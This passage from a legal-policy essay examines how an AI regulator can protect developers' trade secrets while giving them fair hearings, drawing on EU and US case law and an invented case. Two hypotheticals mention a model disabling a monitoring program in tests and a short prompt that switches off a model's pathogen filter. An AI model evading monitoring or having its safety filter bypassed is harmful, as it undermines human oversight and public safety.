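Listening to the developer takes the regulator perhaps a week and can reveal mistakes the regulator would have missed, such as leaving in a figure that lets a rival calculate a secret one. The regulator should also let the developer suggest another form of disclosure, as Hattingh proposes. It should allow only one proposal, by a fixed date, because a developer could otherwise delay the process by submitting one inadequate draft after another.

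Written reasons take up lawyers' time, and the regulator may have to keep some of them confidential. But without them, neither the developer nor a judge can tell whether the regulator weighed the harm or simply acted out of impatience.

Court review can take years. The Commission first asked SEP for the contract in March 1990, and the Court of Justice gave judgment in May 1994. In the meantime, the Commission promised not to tell any national authority what the contract contained until the lower court had ruled, and SEP then dropped its appeals for interim protection. The Court of Justice held that a company can use its right to protect business secrets to challenge the Commission's decision to pass a document on, but not the order to produce it to the Commission. An AI regulator can likewise read a disputed passage at once and argue about publication later.

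US federal agencies follow a similar sequence, though state regulators have their own rules. A 1987 executive order requires federal agencies to notify a company before releasing its confidential commercial information under the Freedom of Information Act, consider its objections, and explain any decision to overrule them. The Supreme Court held in *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979) that a company can ask a federal court to review an agency's decision to release its information.

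A developer that knew its secrets might be published can probably still insist on a hearing first. The D.C. Circuit (2014), the federal appeals court in Washington, considered a similar question in *Ralls v. CFIUS*. Ralls had bought four wind farm companies in Oregon, and President Obama ordered it to give them up on national security grounds, on the advice of a committee that reviews foreign investments. The government argued that the Constitution did not protect Ralls's property rights because it had bought the companies knowing that the president might veto the deal. The court rejected this argument because a government can't avoid giving people a fair hearing by announcing that it may take their property later. So a warning in the law may defeat a claim for compensation, as in *Monsanto*, but leave the developer's right to reply before the regulator publishes.

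How much of a hearing the US Constitution requires depends on what the owner could lose, how far an extra safeguard would reduce the risk of a mistake, and how much the safeguard would burden the government. If a secret is worth millions of dollars and giving notice would delay the regulator by two weeks, the case for notice is strong.

### Limits on use and penalties for leaks

A developer may also fear other parts of the government, such as a ministry that funds a competing AI company. Regulators can reduce this danger with a rule that officials may use a secret only for the purpose for which they obtained it. But the rule can make other laws harder to enforce. Suppose an official reading the 2,000 transcripts finds signs of an unrelated privacy offence. The European Court of Justice did not expect officials to suffer "acute amnesia" about such information. Under the approach it described,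 a national authority couldn't use the information as evidence in its own case, but could consider it when deciding whether to open one.

According to SEP, the Dutch ministry moved its staff between departments, so someone who had read the Statoil contract for a competition case might later help to direct Gasunie. The Court accepted that nobody could effectively require such officials to disregard the terms they had seen. A government that owns part of an AI company faces the same difficulty, and the best solution is to have different officials review trade secrets and handle investments. In the invented case, the three officials who read the trade secrets in the reading room should stay out of AI investment and procurement for a year or two. This could be a serious loss for a government that employs few people with their knowledge.

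Criminal penalties deter deliberate leaks. Under the US Trade Secrets Act, 18 U.S.C. 1905, a federal official who discloses a company's trade secrets without legal authority can be fined, imprisoned for up to a year and removed from her job. The Act doesn't apply to state officials in California, New York or Illinois, and it generally doesn't cover outside experts on contract. State regulators therefore need their own laws, and every regulator needs a contract that makes its experts financially liable for leaks. The Act also doesn't compensate the developer for a lost secret.

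Harsh penalties can make officials too cautious. An official who could go to prison for publishing too much, but faces no penalty for publishing too little, will tend to remove more than necessary, as the developer's own employees do. The Act exempts disclosures that the law authorises, and a regulator can make that protection clearer by having a senior official sign each decision to publish.

### The developer's rights under Regulation 2026/1755

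The European Commission built many of these safeguards into its procedure for AI developers. Article 3(5) lets a developer object, with reasons, to an expert who lacks the required independence or competence. This helps stop someone with ties to a rival from studying the model. But the article applies to experts whom the Commission has already appointed, and the Commission can remove one on this ground only if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves the developer's claim. The standard is presumably so high because a developer might otherwise object to every expert who had ever criticised it. A careful regulator would name its expert to the developer a few days before she sees anything, which is little trouble and lets the regulator correct an honest mistake in time.

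Before the Commission fines a developer, it must send the developer its preliminary findings. Article 7 gives the developer at least 21 days to reply in writing. The draft of March 2026 offered only 14, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). The reply can run to 50 pages of at most 4,700 characters each, or very roughly 39,000 words. Annexes don't count towards the limit if they contain only evidence and are proportionate in length. The page limit leaves plenty of space, but three weeks is a short time to rerun a large test. The developer can ask for an extension before the deadline passes, and the Commission can ignore anything that arrives late.

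The Regulation provides for written observations but not for an oral hearing, which companies accused under EU competition law can request. At a hearing, an official can ask the engineer who ran a test what an odd result means and follow up immediately, whereas the same exchange in writing might take weeks. Formal hearings take time to arrange, and lawyers' speeches may take up much of the hearing itself. The Commission could still choose to invite the developer to a meeting, and in a technical dispute, half a day with two engineers might well be more useful than another 50 pages of written observations.

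Under Article 8, the developer can ask to see the Commission's file once it has the preliminary findings. It receives every document that the findings mention, with other people's secrets removed. A confidentiality ring of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally read the rest of the file unredacted, except for internal papers such as the Commission's own correspondence.

The confidentiality ring matters because a prosecutor is a poor judge of what would help the defence. EU competition law doesn't allow the Commission to decide alone which documents are useful to an accused company, according to a case summary on the legal database Lexploria. In an AI case, the file might contain a rival's tests showing that its model behaves in the same way as the developer's. The developer's expert would see that these tests were relevant even if the Commission had not.

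Members of the ring have a week to ask for a version of a further document that they can show the developer, or for more people to be admitted to the ring. The Commission grants either request only if the developer's defence requires it. In exceptional cases, it can withhold a document even from the ring because disclosure would harm whoever supplied it.

Article 8 also limits use of the file to the case itself and related cases under the AI Act. Older competition law was looser. A judgment published on BAILII held that the Commission didn't have to stop companies from giving national courts documents from its investigations.

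Someone has to prepare and check redacted versions of what may be hundreds of documents. If a confidentiality ring would cause disproportionate delay, the Commission can give the developer redacted documents instead.

### When the regulator has the secret

A regulator may rely on evidence that it can't show the developer, such as a whistleblower's account or a rival's test data. The developer then risks punishment for something it could have explained.

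British judges faced this problem in terrorism cases. In *Home Secretary v AF* (2009), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, ruled on the cases of three men under control orders, which restricted suspects' movements, sometimes almost to the point of house arrest. The government had relied on evidence that neither the men nor their own lawyers could see. Nine judges held that the government had to tell each man enough about the allegations for him to answer them. Lawyers call this giving the gist. The gist doesn't have to include the sources or details of the evidence.

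The judges followed a recent ruling of the European Court of Human Rights, which gave the example of a man accused of attending a terrorist training camp. If the government tells him the place and dates, he may have an alibi, but if it makes only general assertions, he can't do much except deny them.

An AI regulator can apply the same test to its allegations. If it tells the developer, "We have information that you concealed test results", the developer can only deny it. But if the regulator says, "We have information that in March your staff deleted the results of three runs of the new test after seeing them", the developer can look for the runs, and may be able to prove that a machine crashed.

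Lord Hoffmann agreed to the result in *AF* only because the European ruling left him no real choice. He thought the ruling was wrong, since evidence that looks irrefutable to an experienced tribunal usually is, and no procedure can eliminate every mistake. Lord Phillips, who gave the leading opinion, accepted that some secret evidence is so strong that a judge can be sure nothing could rebut it. But he thought judges couldn't reliably tell those cases from ones with an innocent explanation. He also worried about the resentment of people punished without knowing why, and about public confidence in the courts.

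Lord Phillips has the better argument for AI. Test results often look worse than they are because of a software fault or an outdated version of the model, and the developer's engineers are most likely to know. But the European ruling might not require as much for a company facing a modest fine, since *AF* concerned consequences as severe as a control order. EU competition law is a closer comparison. According to a case summary on Lexploria, other companies' secrets can't justify withholding even a redacted version of the evidence or a list of the documents.

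American courts have made an exception for classified information. The D.C. Circuit held that Ralls should have received notice, the unclassified evidence behind the president's decision, and a chance to rebut that evidence. It didn't require the government to disclose anything classified. A rival's trade secrets and a whistleblower's name usually aren't classified, so an AI regulator can't assume the same exception covers them.

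Ralls then had to go back to the lower court. *Judge Orders CFIUS to Disclose Unclassified Information to Ralls* reports that the judge told the committee to show the company its unclassified evidence, accept a written reply and make a new recommendation. The committee handed over 3,487 pages in November 2014, according to vLex's *US Government Produces Unclassified Documents in Litigation Regarding CFIUS Review*. Mondaq pointed out that none of this had yet changed the decision that Ralls must sell. The D.C. Circuit had anticipated that possibility in an earlier case, when it required a hearing even though it had no reason to think the evidence would change the government's mind, because it couldn't presume that the evidence wouldn't.

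Sometimes even the gist would expose a source, such as a whistleblower who was the only person to see the three runs. The regulator should then base its decision on logs or messages that it can show the developer. If it finds none, it may have to drop the allegation, which does less harm than showing employees that the regulator can't protect them.

### Lawyers who cannot consult their client

In the British cases, the government appointed each suspect a special advocate, a lawyer who could read the secret evidence and argue for the suspect in closed hearings. Once the advocate had seen the evidence, they couldn't speak to the suspect again without the court's permission.

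A special advocate can question whether the evidence needs to be secret, look for contradictions in it, cross-examine the government's witnesses and suggest innocent explanations, but she can't supply facts that only her client knows. Special advocates themselves told the House of Lords that they can't contradict the essential features of a secret case without instructions or evidence. This is why the judges insisted that suspects be told the gist of the case against them, even though every suspect had an advocate.

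Suppose a rival gives the regulator a test in which the developer's model disabled a monitoring program 12 times in 100. A special advocate with a good technical expert could notice that the sample is small or that the prompt strongly encouraged the behaviour. Only the developer's engineers might know that the rival had used a setting that customers never see. If the regulator tells them that the allegation concerns attempts to disable monitoring, and which version of the model the rival tested, they can give the advocate that fact before she reads the file.

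A ring of outside lawyers under Article 8 has a similar weakness, because its members can keep talking to the developer but not about what the secret documents contain. English courts are wary of such arrangements in ordinary litigation. EIP's *Rhodia v Neo*, on a dispute between two companies, cites the principle that courts should very rarely deny a party's own staff access to important documents. Neo proposed its chief operating officer for access, an experienced lawyer who didn't discuss prices directly with customers. An AI developer could similarly nominate an engineer who doesn't help design new models. The Regulation bars the developer's employees from the ring, though, so the Commission would have to give the engineer a redacted document instead.

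### Legal privilege and self-incrimination

If regulators could read a company's legal advice, its staff would be less willing to ask lawyers whether something was legal. Legal privilege prevents that harm, but it also keeps some very frank documents from the regulator. Its scope varies by country. The European Court of Justice's *Commission of the European Communities v Akzo Nobel Chemicals Ltd* (2004) was an early decision in a dispute over documents that the Commission had seized during an investigation. In its final decision in 2010, the Court held that emails with a company's in-house lawyer were not privileged in EU competition investigations. American law generally protects such emails. If the Court treats the AI Act in the same way, the Commission could obtain an internal legal memo that an AI developer could withhold from regulators in California.

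Officials who read a document to check whether it is privileged can't easily forget its contents if it is. In the invented case, the regulator therefore gave the incident timeline to one of its lawyers, who had no other part in the review. She found no legal advice in it and passed it to the reviewers. If the developer had still objected, she could have sealed the document until a court ruled.

The right against self-incrimination gives companies only limited protection. In *Orkem v Commission* (1989), the Court of Justice held that the Commission could make a company supply facts and documents that might prove an infringement, but couldn't make it admit one. By analogy, an AI regulator could require a developer to list every run of a test on 4 March and hand over the results, but not to answer "Why did you unlawfully hide the bad runs?"

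US corporations have no constitutional right against self-incrimination, but their employees do. The head of testing in the invented case might refuse to sign a statement about the register if a truthful answer could expose her to prosecution. The regulator can then ask the company to choose someone else to answer for it. The regulator should also tell employees before an interview whether it may use their answers against them personally. Some will then say less, so the regulator shouldn't rely on interviews for facts it could find in the logs.

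### Treating rivals alike

A rival may complain to a regulator about a developer partly in the hope of reading the developer's documents in the regulator's file. The European Court of Justice held in *British-American Tobacco Company Ltd, R J Reynolds Industries Inc v Commission* (1987) that complainants may defend their interests but may never receive documents containing business secrets.

Companies can also try to get competitors' secrets through the courts. In the European Court of Justice's *Varec SA v Belgian State* (2008), Varec had lost a contract for tank tracks to a competitor, Diehl, and asked to see Diehl's tender when it appealed. The Court held that the body hearing such an appeal must be able to withhold information from the parties and their lawyers where necessary. Otherwise, a company might appeal just to read a competitor's secrets. A developer that faces a fine has a stronger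 claim to see the evidence than Varec had, because it is defending itself against an accusation rather than challenging someone else's contract.

Unequal treatment can also come from reviewing developers at different times. If the regulator publishes one company's test method in March and lets another keep a similar method secret in June, the first company is worse off because the regulator changed its mind. The regulator should keep a record of its rulings and explain any departure from them, which takes time but makes later decisions quicker. It should also avoid punishing openness. A developer that publishes a detailed 100-page report gives critics far more to examine than one that publishes ten vague pages, so the regulator should ask both the same questions.

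### Sixteen days for one passage

Article 9(6) of the Regulation has a short procedure for releasing information that somebody claims is secret. The European Commission tells the owner that it will disclose the information unless it receives an objection within one week. If the owner objects, the Commission can issue a reasoned decision with a disclosure date at least a week later. Each period starts on the next working day. A regulator reviewing a published report could borrow this procedure, provided that its own law lets it restore the text. In the invented case, it produces this timetable for the method of the new test:

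| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| Monday 1 March 2027 | The regulator sends the developer the exact text it proposes to publish, with its reasons |
| Tuesday 2 to Monday 8 March | The developer can object and suggest another form of disclosure; the two sides meet on Thursday |
| Tuesday 9 March | The regulator sends its reasoned decision |
| Wednesday 10 to Tuesday 16 March | The developer can ask a court to stop publication |
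| Wednesday 17 March | The regulator publishes, unless a court has told it to wait |

The procedure takes 16 days if the developer uses all its time, or eight if it doesn't object. The regulator can answer an objection overnight only if it has already thought about most of what the developer says, so a month may be more realistic.

At the Thursday meeting, the developer offers to show the test to 20 more specialists in confidence if the regulator keeps the method secret. The regulator refuses, because other developers still couldn't use the test and the specialists couldn't debate it in public. But it accepts the developer's second suggestion, to remove a paragraph on how to generate the questions cheaply. That paragraph accounts for much of the secret's value, and readers don't need it to judge the test.

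If the developer goes to court, publication could take much longer. SEP's request for interim protection alone took eight weeks to decide. Someone who thinks a model is dangerous will reasonably ask why the public should wait.

In most cases, the public can be protected from the model before the secret is published. In an emergency, the Commission can order interim measures under Article 5(3). Suppose that on 3 March the regulator's expert discovers a short prompt that switches off the model's filter for questions about pathogens. The regulator gives the developer until noon the next day to reply, and then orders it to take the model off the market until it has fixed the filter. Nobody has to publish the prompt, and the argument about the test method can continue at its normal pace. The order also gives the developer a strong reason to fix the filter quickly.

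Interim measures can be unfair too, since a developer may permanently lose customers while its model is unavailable. The Regulation sets no minimum time for replying to an interim order and no date when the order must end. The Commission should normally hear the developer first, even if only for a day, and should give each order an expiry date so that it has to review the evidence again. Interim measures also require an apparent infringement, so Article 5(3) doesn't allow the Commission to remove a dangerous model if its developer appears to have complied with the Act.

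An order to withdraw a model also comes too late if thieves have already copied its weights. If hospitals or software companies then need a secret detail to protect themselves, the regulator might have to disclose it to them within hours, where the law allows it. The regulator should still call the developer first, disclose only what the recipients need, and record its reasons that day, so that a court can later review the decision and award compensation if it was wrong.
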